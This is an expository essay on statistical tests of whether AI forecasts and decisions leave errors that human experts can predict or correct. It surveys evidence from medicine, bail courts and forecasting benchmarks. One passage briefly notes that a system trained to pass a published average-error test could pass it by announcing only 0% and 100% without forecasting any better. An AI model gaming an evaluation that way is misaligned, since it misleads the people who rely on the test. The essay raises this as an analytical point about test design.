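One of their examples is a set of ten annual forecasts of American business spending on plant and equipment. The forecasts averaged 32.0 billion dollars and actual spending averaged 32.6 billion, so they had almost no average bias. But the line fitted to actual spending against the forecasts had an intercept of 13.3 and a slope of 0.605. It corrects a forecast of 40 billion to about 37.5 billion, and a forecast of 25 billion to about 28.4 billion. Anyone who knew this could have said that the high forecasts were too high and the low ones too low. The slope's departure from 1 accounted for 44% of the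 mean squared error, and the average bias for only 4%.

A system can therefore pass a test of its average error and fail the joint test. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) reports from earlier work that a zero average error is necessary but not sufficient for passing the joint test. Efficiency needs the joint test because the observer may look at the estimate before predicting the direction of the error.

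The method needs only forecasts and outcomes, not an expert. But ten forecasts is a very small sample, and errors in successive months or years tend to be correlated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses standard errors that account for correlation between errors up to 12 months apart.

This test's main weakness is that it considers only an observer who knows the system's past record. A forecaster who announces the town's average chance of rain every morning leaves that observer nothing to correct. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) simulates forecasts that pass the basic test even though one more variable would improve them. One can detect this by adding that variable to the regression and checking whether its coefficient is zero. If the variable is an expert's forecast, the regression tests whether the expert has anything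 to add.

### Does the expert's forecast add anything?

Let $b$ be the expert's forecast. The tester fits

$$x - a = \lambda(b - a) + v,$$

where $\lambda$ is how far to move from the system's forecast toward the expert's. If $\lambda$ is 0, economists say that the system's forecast "encompasses" the expert's. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) gives the principle in plain terms: if one forecast contains no useful information missing from the other, even the best mixture of the two won't have a smaller squared error.

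An expert can pass this test while being less accurate than the system. In the following example, the system gives every event a 70% probability, and 70% of the events happen, so it is perfectly calibrated.

| Events | System | Expert | Share that happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the list | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| The other half | 70% | 40% | 65% |

The system's mean squared error is 0.210 and the expert's is 0.240. The expert is right about which events are less likely but exaggerates badly. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the best weight and the reduction in squared error it brings:

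$$\lambda = \frac{E[(b-a)(x-a)]}{E[(b-a)^2]}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{E[(b-a)(x-a)]^2}{E[(b-a)^2]}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the gain is 0.002. Moving a fifth of the way to the expert's numbers gives forecasts of 72% and 64%, with an error of 0.208.

Tiwari and colleagues found the same thing in real forecasts, although there the AI was less accurate. Across 4,974 questions, their best language model had a 25% larger error than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the language models' forecasts to the existing ones still cut the error by 3.35%.

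A straight line fitted to yes-or-no outcomes can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve to both forecasts together, then tests whether the coefficient on one of them is zero.

A tester can reach the wrong answer because a weight that looks useful on the questions used to fit it may fail on others. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) fitted weights to combine market prices with forecasts from an AI system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The market price got a weight of 0.14 on one set of questions, but on questions left out of the fitting, the mixture had a higher squared error than the AI alone (0.079 against 0.075).

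The other is that a single weight can hide an expert's value. Suppose the best weight is +0.3 on questions about elections and −0.3 on questions about sport, where the expert reliably departs from the system in the wrong direction. If these departures are of similar size in both subjects, the overall weight is about zero, even though using the expert's forecasts to adjust the system's would improve them in both. Fitting a separate weight for each subject fixes this but leaves less data for each. Tiwari and colleagues blend each subject's weights with the overall ones, in equal shares once a subject has 50 resolved questions.

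A tester also has to decide whether the expert sees the system's forecast first. The definition of efficiency allows this, and an expert may need to see the forecast to notice what is wrong with it. But seeing it may also shift the expert's own forecast toward it. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the existing forecast, the amount the models could add to it fell by about half. People may respond differently, so a careful tester would record the expert's forecast before and after the expert sees the system's.

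### Pairs that look identical to the algorithm

Encompassing tests assume that the expert's contribution is roughly linear. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test without that assumption and applied it to emergency-room doctors.

The doctors were deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Among 3,617 patients, the doctors admitted 86% and decided correctly for 55%. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been correct for 60% and caught 98% of those who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors. On these figures, the score looks at least as good as the doctors.

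The researchers then looked for patients who were identical on all nine facts and put them in pairs. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home. If the doctors' choices carried no information beyond the nine facts, swapping the two decisions would be as likely to improve them as to make them worse. Formally, the hypothesis is

$$x \perp b \mid X,$$

which means that the outcome $x$ and the expert's decision $b$ are independent once we know the algorithm's inputs $X$. To get a p-value, the researchers swapped the decisions at random within pairs, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

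| Pairs of patients | Swaps that would make decisions worse | Swaps that would make them better | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The doctors knew something useful that the score left out. One possible example is whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding more dangerous and aren't among the nine facts. No algorithm that uses only those nine facts could capture everything the doctors were using.

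The test needs a lot of data, because a pair counts only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ. Only 44 of 1,000 pairs did. The cases in each pair must also be alike. When the researchers paired up every patient they could, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't match exactly, and mismatches raise the risk of a false alarm. A language model that reads a whole medical record will almost never see two identical cases. Alur, Laine and colleagues point out that $X$ can instead be the algorithm's own prediction. A tester could then pair questions to which the AI gave the same probability and check whether swapping the expert's answers makes those answers worse. That is close to a direct test of efficiency, but it can't show whether the expert's advantage came from knowing more or from reasoning better.

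In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use larger groups instead of pairs. They pick a class of algorithms and sort cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class can usefully tell one outcome from another. If an expert's judgement still correlates with the outcome within a group, the expert is adding information there. On chest X-rays, the algorithms did at least as well as the experts on average, but human judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The test identifies these patients before anyone knows the diagnosis. The result holds only for the chosen class of algorithms, and a better class might be able to tell those patients apart without human help.

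### Betting against the system

An expert who thinks a system's probabilities are wrong can bet against them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, use the winnings to measure how badly a forecaster has done. The bettor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at the odds the forecasts imply. If $p_n$ is the forecast, $x_n$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and $s_n$ is the stake (negative for a bet against the event), the bettor's capital is

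$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n(x_n - p_n).$$

If the forecasts are right and the bettor never risks more than they have, the chance that their capital ever reaches $C$ times its starting value is at most $1/C$. Multiplying the capital by 20 is therefore evidence against the forecasts at least as strong as a p-value of 0.05.

In the example with 200 events, suppose the expert stakes a seventh of their money each time on the event not happening. At a forecast of 70%, a win adds a third to the capital and a loss removes a seventh. With 84 wins and 116 losses, the expert ends with

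$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{84}\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{116} \approx 536$$

times the starting money. Staking only a fourteenth each time would multiply it by about 78, which is still well past 20. But staking half each time would lose almost everything, even though the expert was right about the direction. A bettor who stakes too much can fail this test despite having found a real bias.

The main advantage of betting is that the tester can stop at any time. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) notes that classical tests require the tester to fix the evaluation period in advance, whereas betting scores remain valid as results arrive. That suits AI systems, which developers may replace before a planned study ends. Forecasts that overlap in time need a stricter threshold. If a system issues a year-ahead forecast every month, the paper's rule raises the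 required multiple from 20 to about 135.

Bets also guard against a record that looks better than it is. Arbital gives the example of someone who makes steady money from a simple strategy of selling options, and who will probably lose it all in one crash. Similarly, an expert might insist that a system's 2% chance of a disaster is too high, and point to 100 occasions without one. If 2% were exactly right, there would still be a 13% chance of such a run. Even an expert who staked everything each time at the system's odds would have multiplied their money by only 7.5.

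### Trying the expert's plan

A plan has no direction in which it is wrong, so a tester of instrumental efficiency asks an expert for a better one and tries both. If $u$ measures how well a plan serves the system's goal, and $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the system's and the expert's plans for task $i$, the test is whether the average difference

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u(Y_i) - u(X_i)\big)$$

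is clearly above zero. This is easy for a chess position or a piece of software, where both plans can start from the same point. For a marketing campaign or a course of treatment, the tester has to choose at random which plan to use on each task. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one then takes about 350 tasks for each kind of plan.

Choosing the measure is difficult. If the expert's advertising campaign sells more but the system's costs less, the result depends on whether sales or cost counts. A tester should fix the measure beforehand and tell both the expert and the system what it is.

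The system's plans may also vary from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt might beat the first as often as the expert does. It helps to add a third plan, which the system produces after reviewing its own first one. If that plan matches the expert's, the system needed more effort rather than a human, though it still wasn't efficient as people were using it.

Arbital notes that financial markets, the usual comparison for efficient estimates, can't be used to judge plans. People can look up a market's estimate of a company's value, but nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power plant. Outside games such as chess, testers have no ready-made efficient performer to compare a system's plans with.

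### What can spoil a test

An expert may outperform the system only because they have information it was not given. For example, a nurse may have seen the patient. This advantage is a good reason to keep consulting the nurse, but it is weak evidence that the system reasons badly. To separate missing facts from poor reasoning, the tester can give the system the nurse's notes and run the test again.

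An expert can seem to improve on an AI just by having more time or better tools. The Bridgewater system's mean squared error on 64 market questions was 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it. Without search, it did worse than if it had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. An expert who had read the news would look impressive next to that version. An expert who forecasts later than the AI has the same advantage, having seen more news.

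Tests on past events can favour the AI if the answers leak into its training data or search results. The Bridgewater team estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the cutoff date, but the effect on their scores was small.

Whether a system's estimates are biased depends on what it was supposed to estimate. Suppose nine parcels out of ten arrive in 2 days and the tenth takes 22, so the average is 4 days. A system that has learned to give the typical time will answer 2, which is exactly right nine times out of ten but 2 days too low on average. The same problem arises with the emergency-room doctors, who were right only 55% of the time partly because they preferred admitting too many patients to missing a dangerous case.

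A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a system predicts high inflation and the central bank raises interest rates in response, inflation may come in below the forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) derives a case in which even the best possible forecast errs in a predictable direction for this reason. Acting on a forecast can also hide what would have happened otherwise. If a bank refuses a loan because a system predicts default, nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid it.

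The expert has to list the cases where the system will be wrong before the outcomes are known, and the tester has to count all of them. An expert who picks out the mistakes afterwards will have a perfect record regardless of skill. Looking afterwards for subjects in which the system did badly is also misleading, though less obviously. If 200 events each have a true 70% chance of happening and the tester sorts them into ten subjects of 20, on average only about 54% of the events in the worst subject will happen, by luck alone. A system that correctly gave every event a 70% chance would therefore seem to be overconfident in that subject.

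If 20 experts with no insight each take a test that such people pass 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Any expert who passes should therefore be retested on new questions. The tester can instead score the experts by betting, because, as *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes, a weighted average of valid betting scores is also a valid score. The tester splits the starting money equally among the 20 experts and tracks the total. If 19 of them lose everything, the last has to multiply their share by 400 to bring the total to 20 times the starting money.

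### Wouldn't a capable AI correct itself?

An argument on Arbital implies that all this testing would be pointless for a sufficiently advanced system. The argument is that any reasoning that lets a person predict an AI's overestimate should also be available to the AI, which could apply the same correction. A commenter there turned this into a short two-premise proof about superintelligences.

1. An AI won't knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
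2. Superintelligences are better than humans at predicting the errors left in their own predictions.

If a human could predict one of the AI's errors, the AI could predict it too (by premise 2) and would already have corrected it (by premise 1), so the AI makes no errors that a human could predict.

The proof has a gap even for a superintelligence, because an AI can be better at a task overall and still make mistakes that a weaker observer can identify. The proof needs the stronger premise that, on every question, the AI has the human's knowledge, can follow the human's reasoning, and does so before it answers.

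Premise 1 already fails for current language models, which have biases that their developers describe in print. The Bridgewater team found that the models hedge toward 50%. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. So an outsider can usually say that a forecast above 50% is too low and one below 50% too high. The team's correction multiplies the log-odds by a constant:

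$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The correction changes a 60% forecast to about 67% and an 80% forecast to about 92%. It lowered the mean squared error on one set of questions from 0.114 to 0.108. The researchers took the correction's constant from earlier work and didn't fit it to these questions, so people could have predicted this bias. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training on human ratings. Their finished system applies the correction as its last step, which makes it less biased than the model inside it, but the engineers made the correction.

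Models also don't reliably use corrections that people give them. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models the current average forecast from people and found no measurable improvement. At least one of these models was very small, so leading systems may do better.

Share prices are efficient because traders profit by correcting mistakes. A trader who thinks a share is underpriced buys it, which raises the price. Arbital points out that nobody can profit in this way by correcting a company's bad decision. A language model's estimates are more like the company's decisions, because a user who notices a bias can't change the answers other people get, and the bias remains until the developer retrains the model.

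Vovk and colleagues prove a version of the self-correction argument with much narrower premises. A forecaster can stop a bettor from ever making money if the bettor must announce, before each forecast, what they would stake at every possible probability, and if the stake changes smoothly with the probability. If the bettor would back the event at low probabilities and oppose it at high ones, they would stake nothing at some probability in between, and the forecaster announces that one. If they would back it at every probability, the forecaster announces 100%.

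The forecaster in this theorem has to know the bettor's strategy, but an AI doesn't know every objection a human might think of. A forecaster can also pass a known test without forecasting well. Vovk and colleagues show that it can keep its total error within 1 forever by announcing only 0% and 100%, choosing each time whichever offsets its earlier errors. A system trained to pass a published test of average error could learn to pass in this way without forecasting any better.

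Some biases would remain however intelligent the forecaster was. Vovk and colleagues discuss an old counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, as if someone read the forecast and did the opposite. Anyone who sees the forecast can tell which way it will be wrong. The forecaster can only protect itself by staying very close to 50% or by choosing its forecast partly at random.

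### When experts look and find nothing

If a search for errors is small, finding none is weak evidence that none exist. With 200 forecasts of 70%, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 9 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Experts could therefore find nothing even if every forecast were biased by 5 points.

A large search has a different limit. If it fails, the result covers only the people who searched and the time and tools they had. If thirty family doctors can't improve on an AI's reading of X-rays, the AI may well be efficient relative to family doctors with ten minutes per image. A specialist in rare lung diseases might still find a pattern in its mistakes, as might the same doctors with a week and access to all of its past readings. A successful search applies to any group that includes the person who succeeded, so one amateur who can reliably predict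 the direction of an error is enough to prove that the AI isn't efficient relative to humanity.

A failure to find predictable errors is more informative when the experts are paid for each error they predict, choose their own questions beforehand, and think in different ways. Anyone reporting such a result should say who searched, for how long, with what tools, on how many cases, and how small a bias they could have detected. Even then, a better-equipped group may later find a predictable error in the unchanged system.

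## Do professionals still improve decisions by overriding an AI?

Doctors, judges and other professionals often see an AI system's advice and then make the decision themselves. Few studies check whether each override was right. Most compare three scores on the same kind of case: the professional alone, the AI alone, and the professional with the AI's advice. Complementarity means the professional with advice scores higher than either the professional or the AI alone. If the assisted professional does worse than the AI alone, the professional's departures from its advice did more harm than good.

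Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of −0.23 means the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

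| People with AI compared with | Average effect (g) |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On creative tasks, the combination did better than the stronger of the two, but this gain rests on 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no detectable difference.

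The comparison is slightly biased against the combination of person and AI. If the two are equally good, whichever scores higher by chance in the experiment becomes the standard to beat. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The uncertainty range overlaps with the 2024 result, so this isn't good evidence that the losses have grown.

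Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the rest don't show whether people did better or worse than the AI would have without them. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it probably includes few tests of the strongest models of 2026.

### Why a stronger AI is harder to correct

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. One experiment they describe used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI's accuracy was 73%, people's was 55%, and people with the AI reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI's accuracy was also 73%, but people's was 81%, and people with the AI reached 90%.

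Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an AI is right on a share $a$ of yes/no questions and a person on a share $h$, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The share of disagreements that the person wins is

$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}.$$

With the hotel-review figures, the person would be right in 31% of disagreements with the AI. A professional who is right 85% of the time and works with an AI that is right 95% of the time would be right in 23% of their disagreements. These shares change if the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases, but on yes/no questions the person is right in most disagreements only if they are more accurate overall.

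A good professional working with a better system should expect to be wrong most of the time when they disagree with it. They can still improve its decisions if they can tell when they are right. That usually takes knowledge about the particular case that the system lacks.

### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Raters who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

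GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which was 16 points above the unassisted doctors after statistical adjustment. Doctors with access to GPT-4 gained almost none of this advantage. The 16-point gap comes from a secondary analysis with a wide margin of error (2 to 30 points), so the true gap could be small.

The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their initial ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Only the last of these is an override, and a doctor who never asks GPT-4 the useful question gets no useful advice to override.

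Later researchers changed how the doctors and the AI worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed.

| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
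| *From Tool to Teammate*, clinician gives an opinion first | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The new workflow helped the clinicians a good deal. They still scored below the AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nothing in either trial suggests that doctors improved the AI's diagnoses.

Doctors seem to lose less by overriding an AI when they are choosing a treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* puts the gain from using GPT-4 at 6.5 points and the extra time at about two minutes per case.

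Novices have more to gain from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found that students' leading diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. This fits the meta-analysis, where people gained most from AI when it was much better than they were. But it does not show that the students improved on the model's own answers.

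### Overrides in live clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The model read their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed more than 9,000 patients.

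Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the model to one more.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those were cases where the officers followed the advice fully, so the panel considered at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures (65%) unjustified.

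This is one of the few direct counts of bad overrides from live practice, but it may make the clinical officers look worse than they were. They had examined the patients, and the panel had not. An officer might have ignored an alert about a missing test because the patient couldn't pay for it, without recording the reason. The panel also saw only cases that triggered a red alert, where the model had already flagged a problem.

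The trial had no group in which staff had to follow the advice, so it can't show whether patients would have done better if staff had always followed it. It found no detectable harm to patients despite the poor override record, but most patients would probably have recovered anyway. With failures this rare, even a fairly large improvement in decisions could be hard to detect.

### Radiologists

Language models seem to help doctors reading radiology cases a little. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though either gain could be due to chance.

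Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test whether professional radiologists benefit from an algorithm's predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that the predictions didn't make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. That suggests the experts' contribution depended on knowing something beyond the image.

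In the chest X-ray study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, human judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for only some patients. Radiologists could make the predictions more accurate by overriding an algorithm for those patients, but overriding it for every patient could make them less accurate.

### Judges and risk scores

Bail decisions are the best place to study overrides because researchers can see the advice, the judge's decision and often the outcome. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge sees that estimate and a recommendation, and may ignore both.

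Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges overrode the program in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some judges override because they are more lenient than the program's designers, not because they disagree about who is risky. To separate these two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 13 of the 80 defendants the program ranks safest would have done so, the judge is worse than the program at telling who is risky.

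But nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using a court that assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released, then extended the line to a judge who releases everybody, which gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this for defendants with risk scores below different cutoffs to estimate how the program would have performed.

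Without that step, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the program, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the program, so some judges can still improve on its decisions.

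The researchers can estimate how many of those good judges there are, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. The good judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the rest. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### A court where the judge did better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. A judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying, and the score was provided in a randomly selected set of hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendations in 30% of hearings without the score and 25% of hearings with it.

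The trial deals with selective labels in a neat way. Let $q$ be the share of defendants who would behave if they got a signature bond. Let $g$ be the share who got one and behaved, and $m$ the share who got one and misbehaved. A judge can be wrong by trusting someone who misbehaves or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved, so the error rate is

$$m + (q - g).$$

Nobody can observe $q$, but the hearings were split at random, so $q$ is the same in both groups apart from chance differences and cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other.

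Seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The score alone would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crimes less accurately than the judge did, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for people who would have done neither. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the program's recommendations as they stood. In the hearings without the score, it would have recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while the judge required it in 25.2%. Some of the program's extra errors could come from too strict a cutoff, and a program with a bad cutoff can still rank defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by comparing the program and the judges at equal release rates, though they also studied a different program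 in a different city. People deciding whether to let a program overrule a judge need to consider both its cutoff and how well it predicts.

### Departures that aren't predictions

Judges also depart from risk scores for reasons other than a different prediction of risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky reform meant to release more people before trial. Judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so the racial gap grew and releases didn't increase overall.

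Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges who followed them were less exposed to criticism if the defendant later offended. A judge who fears criticism will therefore override more often to detain than to release. This may help explain the finding in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that American judges frequently override recommendations to release people and detain them instead.

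A judge who departs from a risk score in sentencing may not be making a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that a sentence has to reflect punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge in Virginia who gave a young offender a shorter sentence than the score suggested may have agreed with the score but had other reasons for the shorter sentence. Bail is a better test of prediction because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

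### Useful information, badly used

An expert whose overrides lower accuracy may have no useful information beyond what the system uses, or may have some but give it the wrong weight. In the second case, someone who weighed the same information properly could improve on the system, so the system isn't efficient relative to that person.

Professionals can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half of the patients with some symptom have a disease, and an AI estimates from one patient's X-ray that the chance of disease is 70%. A doctor sees the same shadow on the X-ray and would also have estimated 70%. The AI's estimate adds nothing to the doctor's reading, so the chance is still 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the two sets of odds and gets 49 to 9, or 84%.

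The doctor also knows the patient's medical history, which the AI doesn't. Say it either halves the odds of disease or doubles them.

| Medical history | Share of these patients | Right probability | AI | Doctor who counts the X-ray twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the odds | 43% | 54% | 70% | 73% |
| Doubles the odds | 57% | 82% | 70% | 92% |

The average squared distance from the right probability is 0.020 for the AI and 0.021 for the doctor. The doctor does slightly worse despite having valuable information that the AI lacks. Someone who compared only their accuracy would conclude that the doctor had nothing to add.

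To separate what judges know from how well they use it, Angelova and colleagues trained a program to predict judges' decisions from the facts available to the risk score. The program copies the judges' general habits but leaves out whatever else influenced them in a particular case. The good judges did considerably better than their copy, so whatever it left out was helping them. The other judges did considerably worse than theirs, which means that the same kind of extra information only added noise to their decisions.

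The researchers could also see most of the information the judges used, because judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The report included details the risk score ignored, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's warnings. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict a lot. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

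Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the same idea worked in an earlier study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program to imitate judges. The program reduced crime more than the judges did, and it repeated their usual mistakes but not their one-off ones. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and were especially likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor.

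Alur, Laine and colleagues found that emergency-room doctors were right less often than a rule based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, but the doctors had information the rule left out.

### Where overriding looks least useful

The evidence that most overrides don't help is strongest for bail decisions like those Angelova and colleagues studied. The judges were doing their real jobs, the court assigned cases almost at random, and the law gave the judge and the program the same goal. But the evidence comes from one city, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime because they depend on where the police are looking.

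Hiring may be similar. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite research in which many doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. If so, people with expertise and a personal stake are sometimes right to depart from guidelines.

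On written diagnostic cases, language models alone have done at least as well as doctors using them, and in Goh and colleagues' trial the model did much better. These trials have the advantage of a clear scoring guide. The models tested are older than the best ones of 2026, so doctors would probably have even less to correct if the trials were repeated with current models.

A written case can't test a doctor's main advantage, though, which is seeing the patient in person. The doctor and the model read the same text, and its writer has already decided which facts matter. A doctor in the room might notice that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, or that a parent seems frightened to answer. A model that reads only the notes will miss both unless someone writes them down. None of the trials described here let an AI treat real patients alone, so they can't show how often a doctor's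 override would correct its mistakes.

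## Can human forecasters still improve on AI forecasts?

Forecasting is one of the easiest places to check whether people can still improve on an AI, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. Someone who forecasts next month's oil price finds out the actual price within weeks, while a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have come to court.

### World events

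Researchers usually grade yes/no forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts the average score $B$ into an index,

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B}),$$

which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for someone who always answers 50%.

All of ForecastBench's questions are about the future, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The models are compared with 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

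The gap between AI and the best human forecasters has closed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, 0.101 (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before.

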